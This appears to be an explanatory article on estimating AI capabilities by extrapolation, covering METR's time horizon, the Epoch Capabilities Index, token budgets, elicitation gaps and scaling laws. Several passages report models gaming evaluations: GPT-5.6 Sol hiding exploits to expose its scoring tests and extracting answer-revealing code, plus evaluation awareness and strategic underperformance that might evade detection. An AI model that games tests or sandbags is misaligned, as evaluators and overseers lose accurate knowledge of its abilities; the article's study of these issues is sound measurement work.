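# Estimating AI Capabilities by Extrapolation and Simulation, Without Testing the Model Directly

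## What a capability estimate is and why it may be made without running the test

A capability estimate is a statement of how well an AI model would do on a given kind of task under stated conditions. Evaluators usually make one by running the model on such tasks and counting its successes. Sometimes they can't, because the model does not exist yet, its developer keeps it in-house, or the test is too slow, too easy or too dangerous. They then work from other evidence, such as the scores of smaller models, results on related tests or the record of past progress. The model being estimated is called the target model, and the models that supply the evidence are called the reference models. Estimates can affect which safeguards developers use, since many developers have committed to choosing safeguards based on what their models can do, as Kwa, West and colleagues noted in *Measuring AI Ability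 to Complete Long Tasks* (2025).

### Capability, elicitation and the gap between them

A capability is what a model can do when someone sets it up well, whether or not it does so in ordinary use. Capabilities are specific to a kind of task, so a single figure for "AI research" would hide differences between the tasks involved. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a November 2026 account of how the company uses AI agents in its own research, gives estimated success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

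Evaluators measure capabilities with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them. On longer tasks they test an agent, which is a model combined with a scaffold. The scaffold is software that gives the model tools, feeds the results back to it, and keeps the exchange within the length of text the model can handle. The basic scaffold that Kwa and colleagues used gives the model Python, a command line, and little else. A score therefore measures the model and scaffold together, and a better scaffold can raise it without any change to the model.

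Direct elicitation means running the model on the task and making a serious effort to draw out its best performance. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, does this. Staff first try the model on a small development set, choose a scaffold and fix failures unrelated to ability. They then run the model six independent times on every task in a separate, larger test set, check that its token budget was large enough, and review suspicious successes by hand.

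Suppose a coach wants to know how fast a swimmer can cover 1,500 metres. The direct way is to rest her, give her a clear lane and time her over the distance, preferably more than once. If she swims tired and in traffic, even an accurate time will be a poor guide to her best. In AI testing, the difference between the performance a test recorded and the best the model could have been made to give is called the elicitation gap. A coach without a 1,500-metre time can still estimate one from the swimmer's 400-metre times or her progress over the season. The estimate may be quite good, but unlike a timed swim, it depends on the assumption that those shorter swims or that progress can predict her time over 1,500 metres.

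A model's score can fall below its actual capability for mundane reasons, such as a scaffold that cuts off half the instructions or a refusal that a little further training would remove. Evaluation awareness is harder to deal with. A model may show signs of telling a test from ordinary use, and may behave differently in each. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a November 2026 commentary, quotes OpenAI documentation reporting that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more such signs than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. This doesn't prove that GPT-6.2 Astra's scores were too low, but it weakens the presumption that a recorded score reflects a model's full capability.

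Recorded scores can also be too high. When METR (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks, it detected cheating at a higher rate than for any public model it had evaluated on the same kind of scaffold. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to expose the tests that would score it, and in another it extracted source code that revealed the expected answer. People judge indirect estimates against direct elicitation, but in this case direct elicitation produced no settled number, because the result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated the cheating runs.

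### The time horizon

METR's time horizon is a common measure in this field. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, at which a model is predicted to succeed at a stated rate.

Kwa and colleagues built it from 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a second or so (which of these four files is a shell script?) and the longest around 30 hours. Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks, and the geometric mean of their successful times became the task's length, t. The researchers then ran each agent about eight times per task, marked each run as a success or a failure, and fitted a logistic curve for each model:

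P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The fit estimates two numbers for each model, h and β. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer.

The same curve gives the horizon at any other success rate p. Setting P(success) to p and solving for t, with natural logarithms, gives t = h × (p/(1 − p))^(−1/β). At 80% the odds p/(1 − p) are 4, so the 80% horizon is h divided by 4^(1/β). For Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Kwa and colleagues found a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of around 15 minutes. Those figures imply a β of about 1, which simplifies the formula for P(success) to h/(h + t) and puts the model's chance on a four-hour task at roughly 20%.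 A steeper curve brings the two horizons closer together. At β = 2, the 80% horizon would be half the 50% horizon.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. According to METR, it always succeeded on about a third of tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people who were new to the problem. On a small set of issues from METR's own code, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers.

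The formula also assumes that difficulty for a model rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems with a flexible curve. Difficulty was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to linear elsewhere. A model whose horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore advanced much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to five hours, though both horizons grew tenfold. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, estimates that a systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between individual people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A horizon of "12 hours" is best treated as only somewhat more precise than an order of magnitude.

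### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The other measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI. It addresses a problem with any single benchmark, which is that models of different ability can all score near zero or all score near 100%. The benchmark only distinguishes models that score between those extremes, and models now pass through that range quickly.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) describes the method behind the index, which combines many benchmarks. The method assumes that each model's capability can be expressed as one number, much like a chess player's Elo rating, and that each benchmark has a difficulty on the same scale. A statistical fit then finds the capabilities and difficulties that best account for all the published scores at once. Two models can therefore be compared even if they never took the same test.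 The data covered around 40 benchmarks and 200 models.

Ho and colleagues call the single number over-simplified, and it can mislead about a particular capability. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two at the top of the ECI, on real tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch sets for an employee.

### Why the test may not be run

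The simplest reason to estimate a capability without running the test is that the model does not exist yet. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* gives a rough forecast of the time horizon of the best model at the end of 2026, made when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours. The forecast put the median at 24 hours to allow for a possible speed-up, with a 20th percentile of around 15 hours and an 80th of around 40. Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5 and measured about 12 hours, already half the median forecast.

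In other cases, the model exists but outsiders cannot access it. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR researchers who spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic in 2026 described three unreleased models, whose training runs had finished between July and October. Such access is at the company's discretion, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), and Anthropic redacted the most important evidence from the published report. Access can also be limited. Before the release of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had 10 business days with the model and used five tasks for its capability testing.

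Even evaluators who have access to a model can lack the time and labour to test it. The thousand or so runs behind one of METR's time horizons should take a day in theory, but broken infrastructure, faulty tasks and the review of suspected cheating stretch the process to at least one or two weeks. METR does not promise to cover every notable model, and in early September 2026 its public list still had no horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. Building new tests takes even more labour. Timing two people on each of fifty new 32-hour tasks requires 3,200 hours of specialist work before any model is run.

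A test can also be too easy. The logistic fit needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it passes to estimate h. Once a model solves some of the hardest tasks in the suite, a wide range of values for h fits the data about equally well. Claude Opus 4.6 is the standard example. Its estimate was 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The version of the suite that METR (2026) released in January also had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and only five of those had measured human times. The others relied on estimates. In May METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

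That limit applied to the test suite in use at the time. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's newer evaluations of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added far longer and more open-ended tasks. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the results useful. Harder tasks once again produce the failures needed for a fit, but they also tend to need human judges, which makes each measurement slower.

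Some tests are dangerous to run. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) links to OpenAI's account of a breach of the company's own infrastructure on 19 July 2026, during evaluations of its models' hacking ability. Evaluators have good reason not to use a real network to test whether a model can break into one.

Other tests need human subjects. To measure how much a model adds to someone's work, an experimenter would have to assign people to work with and without it, then wait for the results. METR had no such trial at Anthropic, only informal polls and interviews. According to The Indian Express, staff using the most capable internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as when unaided. Such self-reports are quick and cheap to collect, but they measure what people believe about their output.

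### The routes to an indirect estimate

Evaluators have five main ways to estimate a capability without testing for it. Each replaces the missing measurement with an assumption, and the estimate can fail if that assumption is wrong.

| Route | What the evaluator uses | What has to be true | Contact with the target model |
|---|---|---|---|
| From smaller models | Scores of smaller models, set against their size, data or training compute | The fitted curve still holds at the target's scale | None |
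| From other tests | The target's scores on other tests, and reference models' scores on those tests and the missing one | The tests relate to each other for the target as they did for the reference models | Runs on other tests |
| From past dates | The best scores so far, by release date | Progress keeps its past rate and form | None |
| From partial or easier successes | Steps completed, easier versions solved, or odds of success inferred from many attempts | Easier successes bear a known relation to success on the full task | Limited runs on the task or parts of it |
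| From simulated people or settings | Results with artificial users, workplaces or networks | The artificial version gives the same result as the real one would | Runs in the artificial setting |

Estimates from smaller models use a scaling law, a fitted formula (often a power law) that relates a model's error or score to its size, data or training compute. Like projections from past dates, these estimates are extrapolations, which extend a fitted relation beyond the range of its data. Estimates from other tests depend on calibration, which means fitting the relation between two measures on reference models so that one can predict the other. Simulation replaces people, a setting or a data-generating process with an artificial substitute.

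Several of these routes involve running the target model, but without full elicitation on the task in question. An indirect estimate can therefore also contain an elicitation gap, either from the target's own limited runs or from careless testing of the reference models.

An estimate from November 2026 shows how much can depend on the assumption. Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's internal version of the ECI to estimate that the most powerful available models could handle tasks of 30 to 40 hours. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reproduces his chart and objects that on real work inside AI companies, models reach 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. At the same 80% rate, the horizons inferred from the index are 41 times Google's figure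 and 33 times OpenAI's. Part of that gap probably arises because METR bases its task lengths on newcomers' times, while a company's own researchers know their code. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers, but a difference of that size would still leave some of the gap unexplained. The index may predict success on METR's tasks well and success on OpenAI's own work poorly, because these are different capabilities.

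## Stating what is estimated and auditing the data behind it

Suppose an analyst writes that a new model, Model X, has "about a 20-hour horizon". Two careful evaluators could test this and get 8 hours and 60 hours. One might have tested a pre-release version with a small token budget and counted every run in which it cheated as a failure, while the other tested the finished model with a large budget and a more lenient rule on cheating. Neither result would refute the estimate, because the analyst never specified the conditions.

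To make the claim checkable, the analyst must fix every choice that could change the result before anyone measures it. The right-hand column below shows one way to do this for Model X, using illustrative values.

| Question | Checkable version of the claim |
|---|---|
| Which model and checkpoint? | The version of Model X on public sale |
| Which tasks? | Software tasks of METR's kind, in a named suite with at least 30 tasks longer than 20 hours |
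| Whose time sets the length of a task? | Skilled contractors who are new to it |
| Which scaffold? | METR's basic one, ReAct |
| How large a token budget? | 100 million tokens per attempt |
| How many attempts? | Six per task, each of which counts separately |
| What counts as success? | A pass from the automatic scorer, with detected cheating marked as failure |
| By when? | A measurement before 31 March 2027 |
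| What kind of figure? | A median forecast of 20 hours for the 50% horizon, with an 80% prediction interval of 10 to 40 hours |

A checkpoint is a saved state of a model from some point in its training, and several checkpoints can have almost the same name. For example, METR's public list has an entry for "Claude Mythos Preview (early)", which may not be the version that someone else tested.

The choice of tasks can change an estimate considerably. In January 2026 METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and remeasured some models. GPT-5's time horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while that of a GPT-4 version from late 2023 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for selecting them. Horizons vary more outside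 software work, and METR expects them to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

The table requires tasks longer than 20 hours because METR's January suite gives unreliable measurements above 16 hours, so nobody could have checked the claim on that suite.

The scaffold had a smaller effect in METR's case. When METR moved its tests from its own software, Vivaria, to a framework called Inspect, it ran five models on the original tasks in both. GPT-4o's horizon went from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's went from 122 to 164 minutes. Only GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly differently on the two systems, and both did better on Vivaria.

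The number of attempts matters when an evaluator counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, at least one of n attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. Three attempts at 50% give 87.5%. Real attempts are rarely independent, though. GPT-5 failed every time on about a third of the tasks near its horizon, so a few retries would raise its success rate on those tasks from roughly half to two-thirds at most. Very many retries can still produce rare successes. METR quotes a finding that the accuracy of AlphaCode, a program-writing system, rose from near zero on the first try to over 15% with 1,000 retries and over 30% with a million. Those successes are useful only if the user can easily pick out the correct answer.

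Finally, the claim has to specify whether 20 hours is a best guess or an upper bound. A later measurement of 30 hours would refute the bound but be consistent with the guess. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR gave a point estimate of 162 minutes and a range of 75 to 350 minutes. Someone comparing two models would use the point estimate, but someone deciding whether existing safeguards suffice should look at the top of the range. Readers tend to drop the range. In a January note from METR (2026), a main contributor to the original horizon paper complains that many people overstate how precise the measurements are.

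A 50% horizon also doesn't determine the model's success rate on tasks of other lengths. A 20-hour horizon implies 80% success on five-hour tasks if the slope β is 1, and 94% if β is 2. If an analyst also states the 80% horizon, others can test the claim on five-hour tasks, which cost far less to build than 20-hour ones.

### The scoring rule

The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol is the clearest case of a result that depends on how success is defined. METR (2026) counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment, or uses a strategy the task forbids, instead of solving the task within the expected limits. It normally marks such runs as failures, which gave GPT-5.6 Sol a 50% horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. When METR counted the same runs as successes, the estimate was over 270 hours. When it discarded them, the estimate was 71 hours,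 with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.

Each rule assumes something about what the model would have done without the exploit. Marking the runs as failures is right only if the model couldn't have solved those tasks without cheating; otherwise it makes the horizon too low. Counting them as successes makes it too high unless finding the exploit took as much skill as the task itself. Discarding them would be neutral only if the model had cheated at random, but the discarded runs included all the data on several long tasks, the ones that could have shown the length at which the model stops succeeding.

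Evaluators would have to close the loopholes and repeat the test, since the model could cheat again if they only reran the same tasks. They would also need to record the prompts, because METR believes the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

METR tested the model directly but doesn't regard any of the three resulting figures as a robust measurement. It instead relied on indirect evidence, from other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend, to conclude that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks.

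Anyone who uses GPT-5.6 Sol as a reference model inherits this ambiguity. The choice of how to score the model can alone change the figure from 11.3 hours to 270 hours. That is more than four and a half doublings, or about 20 months of progress at METR's doubling time of 131 days.

### The token budget

An evaluator has to set a budget for how much text an agent can produce, measured in tokens (short chunks of characters). The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, varied this budget and recorded how scores changed. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, agents solved around 8% of its narrow hacking tasks only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more, and some of those tasks took up to 50 million.

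One of AISI's harder tests is "The Last Ones", an artificial network for practising cyberattacks, which would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. No model that AISI tested could finish it with a budget under 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped every run at 10 million would have recorded only failures, and could not have told whether a model lacked the skill or ran out of tokens. The claim about Model X therefore assumes a budget of 100 million tokens.

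A fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first because long tasks need more tokens. AISI compared the fewest tokens that any agent needed for a task with the time the task takes a person, across 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of its own. The relation was roughly a power law:

tokens needed ∝ (human time)^a, with a between about 0.7 and 1.0

When a = 1, a task twice as long needs twice the tokens. With a given token budget, even a capable agent will therefore usually fail tasks beyond a certain length. The budget doesn't affect short tasks, because the agent can still attempt them in full.

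A limited token budget can also distort a trend. For example, three models released a year apart might be able to handle tasks of 2, 8 and 32 hours with unlimited tokens. If the evaluator's budget runs out on tasks longer than about 10 hours, the first model's score is unaffected and the second's drops slightly, but the third scores about 10 hours instead of 32. A line through these scores would show progress slowing sharply in the last year, even though each new model could handle tasks four times as long as the one before.

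AISI found a distortion of this kind in its own data. It had estimated that horizons on its hacking tasks had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, but that estimate came from runs limited to 2.5 million tokens. With 50 million tokens, the fitted trend for models from the past year is about 60% steeper, which makes the doubling time almost two-fifths shorter. The larger budget raised the 80% horizon of frontier models from roughly 2 hours to 14. If tokens had been the only limit, the power law would have given at least a twentyfold gain from 20 times the tokens. The gain was only sevenfold, so the models were also limited by their ability.

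Not every test has this problem. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model in AISI's comparison reached its best score within its usual budget. Extra tokens seem to help most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code. A small budget is also sometimes deliberate. METR quotes an explanation from AISI that without the 2.5-million-token cap, success rates were so high that no one could calculate a horizon. A tight cap can make a test that has become too easy useful again, and it allows a fair comparison of models with the same token budget, but it doesn't show their best performance.

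Evaluators can expose the error by raising the token budget on even a few of the long tasks. Repeating the test at the same budget won't reveal it, because every run stops at the same limit. If the score is still rising when the tokens run out, it is a lower bound on the capability, and the evaluator should report it as one.

### Weak elicitation and deliberate underperformance

An indirect estimate depends on measurements of reference models, so even a precise claim can be wrong if those measurements are wrong. An error in one of them can raise or lower the estimate, depending on where the error occurs.

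If an older model had a measured horizon of 1 hour and a model from a year later had one of 4 hours, growth at the same rate should bring next year's model to 16 hours. If poor testing had halved the newer model's score to 2 hours, the forecast would drop to 4 hours. If it had halved the older model's score instead, growth would appear eightfold and the forecast would rise to 32 hours. Underestimating the older model therefore makes the future model look more capable. If poor testing had halved both scores, the growth rate would still be correct, and the forecast would be halved to 8 hours. In a trend based on many models, an error in one model's score has a smaller effect, but in the same direction.

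An evaluator can easily leave an elicitation gap in a reference model's score. Guidelines from METR sort failures into three kinds. Spurious failures have an easy fix that would work on any task, as when an agent gives up with most of its tokens unused or leaves part of the job for a person to finish. Real failures, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical idea, have no obvious fix. Trade-offs fall in between, because a fix for one task would hurt performance on another. For example, checking every step may make an agent run out of tokens on a long task but can help it succeed on a short one. METR advises fixing all spurious failures, even those that first appear in the final test, and leaving real ones once an honest effort to fix them on practice tasks has failed.

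More runs with the same setup narrow the confidence interval but don't reveal whether weak elicitation has made the score too low. METR's guidelines list several warning signs of weak elicitation, such as a model following instructions less reliably than its predecessors, often failing easy tasks, or swinging between very low and very high scores on the same task. The guidelines also propose testing the procedure on a "password-locked" model, which is trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. If evaluators can't recover an ability they know is there, they have little reason to trust their other results. METR described these recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses" and had not yet run a full evaluation that followed them.

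It may be too late to repeat the test on old reference models. When METR introduced its January suite, it measured only 14 of the 33 models for which it had earlier figures, partly because some were no longer available. Its long-run trend combines the new results with old ones for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. An auditor can at least ask how hard the original testers tried, and whether they tried equally hard with every model.

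A model might also hold back on purpose. It would have to recognise that it was being tested, have some reason to score low, and be able to do so convincingly. This would lower its score just as weak elicitation does, but the usual remedies, such as a better scaffold, may not work on a model that is trying to score low. Repeating the test doesn't help either if the model behaves the same way each time. Evaluators need other evidence, and so far they have relied mainly on the model's written reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning helped METR judge that the model was unlikely to be underperforming strategically. OpenAI's answers to a checklist of questions added to METR's confidence.

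That judgement holds only as far as the reasoning is honest and complete. In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR took some comfort from how openly the model misbehaved, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. METR said it might worry more about future models that misbehaved much less, since they could have learned to avoid detection. An estimate built on reference models is most at risk if the tendency to avoid detection grows with capability. The newest scores would then need the largest upward correction, and the trend would appear flatter than it is.

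### Contamination and ceilings

Contamination means that test tasks or their solutions were in a model's training data. It usually raises the score, since the model can recall answers instead of working them out. Rerunning the model on the same tasks reproduces the inflated score, so an evaluator needs fresh tasks or a comparison of scores on public and private tasks.

METR (2026) made that comparison in March, in an analysis of how much its horizons depend on its modelling choices. Of the 228 tasks in the January suite, 34 had appeared in public with their solutions. Leaving them out changed most models' 50% horizons by no more than 5 to 10% in either direction. The exception was Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

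METR doubts that contamination caused the drop, although it looks that way. The drop came almost entirely from the suite's five tasks from RE-Bench, a collection of AI research problems in which the agent has to optimise something, such as the speed of a program. Opus 4.6 succeeded in every run of one task that Claude Opus 4.5 had always failed. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign in its own simple checks that the model had memorised them. Opus 4.6 also does unusually well on other optimisation tasks. The drop more likely shows that five tasks out of 228 can move a leading model's horizon by several hours, which an auditor cannot see from the final figure alone.

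When a model passes nearly everything in a suite, ceiling effects distort the estimate. Ordinary percentage scores make strong models look more alike than they are, so an estimate built on those scores comes out too low. For a fitted horizon, the direction of the error is less certain, because the central estimate depends increasingly on the assumed shape of the curve.

A ceiling is easier to detect than the other errors because it shows up as a score near 100% or a very wide interval. Adding harder tasks removes it, but repeating the same tasks does not. When METR increased the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31, the upper limit for Opus 4.5 dropped from 4.4 to 2.3 times the point estimate. However, METR's February progress report (2026) already described the larger suite as nearly saturated.

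### Human times that nobody measured

The task lengths are another weak point of the horizon, because 26 of the 31 longest tasks in the January suite had only estimated lengths. METR checked the accuracy of such figures on tasks that several people had completed and on tasks with both an estimate and a measured time. It found that 80% of individual attempts fell within about a factor of 3 of the true length, and 80% of estimates within a factor of 4, so a task listed at 16 hours could plausibly be a 4-hour task.

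Errors of this sort don't cancel out at the top of the range. When task lengths are noisy, the tasks that appear longest disproportionately have overestimated lengths, so a model that solves them gets credit for longer work than it did. METR therefore expects the noise to raise the 50% horizons of the most capable models. It also expects the noise to lower 80% horizons, because those are more sensitive to long tasks mislabeled as short.

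METR tried to estimate the size of the effect with a method called SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate". Analysts can't take the noise out of the data, but they can put more in. METR added artificial noise to the task lengths, refitted the horizon, and saw how much it rose as the noise grew. It then fitted this relation:

h(λ) = h(0) × e^(kλ)

Here h(0) is the horizon from the original data, λ is the amount of added noise as a multiple of the noise already in the data, and k is estimated from the fit. Setting λ to −1 corresponds to removing the original noise and gives a corrected horizon of h(0) × e^(−k). For Opus 4.6, this correction lowered the 50% horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 38 minutes and raised the 80% horizon by 9%.

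This correction is an extrapolation from datasets with added noise to one with none. Adding as much noise as the data already contained had no effect on the horizon in some simulations and more than doubled it in others. METR says the true correction for frontier models might be around 30%, but could be anything from zero to 60%. In a cruder check, METR capped all task lengths at eight hours, which lowered recent horizons by 10 to 15%.

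Testing the models more often would not reveal errors in the human times. Timing more people on the same tasks would reduce the random part of the error, but it wouldn't reveal a bias that those people share. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR's human times come from a very small and unrepresentative group. If everyone in that group takes twice as long as the workers a reader has in mind, every horizon is twice as long as it should be for that reader's purposes, though the rate of growth stays the same.

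### Errors in the fit

Fitting the curve can introduce an error even when the data are perfect, and METR found one in its own code. Until 3 March 2026, the fit included regularization, a penalty that pulls a fitted parameter towards zero. The penalty grew with the square of the slope β, so the fitted curves were slightly shallower than the ones that best matched the results.

For a strong model, most of the data are successes on shorter tasks, which hold the upper end of the curve in place. A shallower curve falls more slowly from there and crosses 50% at a greater task length. For a weak model, most of the data are failures, and the same flattening moves the crossing point to shorter tasks. The mistake therefore raised the estimated horizons of new models and lowered those of old ones, which made progress look faster than it was. According to METR, the fix reduced the 50% horizons of recent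 models by up to 20% and changed those of earlier ones less. Finding the mistake required examining the method, because results from more test runs would have gone through the same faulty fit.

A related weakness comes from the logistic curve itself, not from a coding mistake. The curve assumes that a capable model almost never fails a very easy task, but real agents occasionally do. A failure on a task where the curve predicts 99.9% success counts heavily against the fit, so the software flattens the whole curve. When METR changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes into successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over 2 hours.

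METR then tried about ten other ways of fitting the curve. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. To compare the methods, METR hid one family of related tasks at a time and predicted the results from the rest. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model gave the most accurate predictions. This is useful evidence about tasks like those in the suite, but it can't show which curve is right for tasks longer than 30 hours, because the suite has no tasks that long.

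The effects on Opus 4.6, the top model when METR did the analysis, add up to a good deal:

| Treatment of the data | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Standard fit, after the March correction | 11 h 59 min |
| Failures on tasks under 15 minutes changed to successes | about 9 h |
| Correction for noisy human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Public tasks left out | 7 h 11 min |
| Public tasks left out, and correction for noise | 5 h 20 min |

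All of these alternatives lie within the published interval of 5 to 66 hours, and METR still considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the analysis. But they are all below the headline figure of 12 hours, so an analyst who treats that figure as a neutral midpoint is probably starting too high. Going from 12 hours to 5 hours 20 minutes lowers the estimate by a little over one doubling, or about five months of progress at METR's doubling time of 131 days. METR found that noise in the human times had no substantial effect on the 50% horizons of models before Opus 4.5, so correcting for it would also reduce the slope of the trend line, by lowering its end with little change at its beginning.

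## Predicting a large model from smaller ones

Before training a large model, a developer can train a series of much smaller ones in the same way, measure how they improve with scale, and extend the trend to the planned model. This works well for predicting loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, but is much less reliable for predicting task scores, which most people care about more.

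### From compute to loss, and from loss to score

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its penalty at each token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. Its loss is the average penalty over text it was not trained on. A loss of 2.3 means the model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 10%.

The evaluator trains the small models on the same data with the same methods, then records each one's loss and the compute that went into it. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations in training, roughly 6ND for a model with N parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and D training tokens. The evaluator then fits a scaling law to the results:

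L(C) = E + aC^(−b)

E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with unlimited compute because text is partly unpredictable. The other term shrinks by the same proportion each time compute grows tenfold. If b is 0.1, it falls to about 79% of its previous value.

The next step relates loss to the task. The evaluator runs the same small models on the task and fits their scores S against their losses, usually with a sigmoid:

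S(L) = γ + (1 − γ)/(1 + e^(α(L − β)))

Here γ is the score from guessing, such as 25% on questions with four options. β is the loss at which a model is halfway between guessing and a perfect score, and α determines how steeply the score rises as the loss falls. To predict the target's score, the evaluator puts the target's compute into the first formula and the resulting loss into the second. Loss is a useful intermediate step because two models with the same loss tend to score alike, even if one is larger and the other was trained on more text, as long as their training data are similar.

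Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, tested a version of this method on 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They predicted the loss of two models from small runs that used 300 times less compute. They also predicted the 6.9-billion-parameter model's average error on 17 tasks to within 1 percentage point, but this required larger runs, at a twentieth of that model's compute. Predicting the error took about 1,000 GPU hours of training, compared with 100 for predicting the loss.

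Their formula also covers over-training, the common practice of training a small model on far more text than is efficient because a small model is cheaper to run afterwards. If M is the number of training tokens per parameter, the law becomes:

L(C, M) = E + (aM^η + bM^(−η))C^(−η)

Over-training shifts the loss curve upwards but barely changes its exponent, η. An evaluator who fitted the simpler law at 20 tokens per parameter would therefore underestimate the loss of a model trained at 640.

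In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the two steps to individual tasks. On four multiple-choice tasks, they predicted the accuracy of two models, with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, to within 2 percentage points.

### How a small error in loss grows

The figures in this example are invented. An evaluator has four small models and wants to predict how a fifth, with ten times the compute of the largest, will perform on a task with four answer options. The fitted loss law is L = 1.70 + C^(−0.1), where C is compute in multiples of the smallest model's. The fitted sigmoid has α = 20 and β = 2.10.

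| Model | Compute | Loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2.70 | 25% |
| B | 10 | 2.49 | 25% |
| C | 100 | 2.33 | 26% |
| D | 1,000 | 2.20 | 34% |
| Target (predicted) | 10,000 | 2.10 | 63% |

Suppose the predicted loss could be off by 0.05 in either direction. That is an error of only 2.4%, but it puts the score anywhere between 46% and 80%. The target lies on the steepest part of the sigmoid, where the slope is α(1 − γ)/4, so each 0.01 of loss there moves the score by 3.75 percentage points. For a larger target with a predicted loss of 1.90, the same error would give a range of only 96% to 99.5%.

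The sigmoid adds its own error. Models A to C do little better than guessing, so the evidence for the sigmoid's shape comes almost entirely from D. If β could be off by 0.03 and the two errors are independent, the combined error is the square root of 0.05² + 0.03², or about 0.058, which widens the range to 43–83%.

The errors in the two curves may not be independent, because both are fitted to the same few models. It is safer to resample the small models many times, refit both curves each time, and report the spread of the predicted scores. A range taken from the sigmoid alone is too narrow because it treats the predicted loss as exact.

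### GPT-4 and Owen's back-test

The best-known success of this approach appears in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI predicted its final loss on the company's own code from models trained with up to 10,000 times less compute. The prediction was accurate. OpenAI also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a set of short Python programming tasks, using models with up to 1,000 times less compute. It registered the predictions before training finished. This time it went directly from compute to a transformed score:

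−mean(log(pass rate)) = A × C^(−k)

The pass rate is the share of attempts at a problem that succeed, and A and k are positive constants from the fit.

OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and divided the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. It published the graph for the third-easiest group and called its predictions for that group very accurate, but gave no error figure. The predictions for four of the other groups were almost as accurate, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

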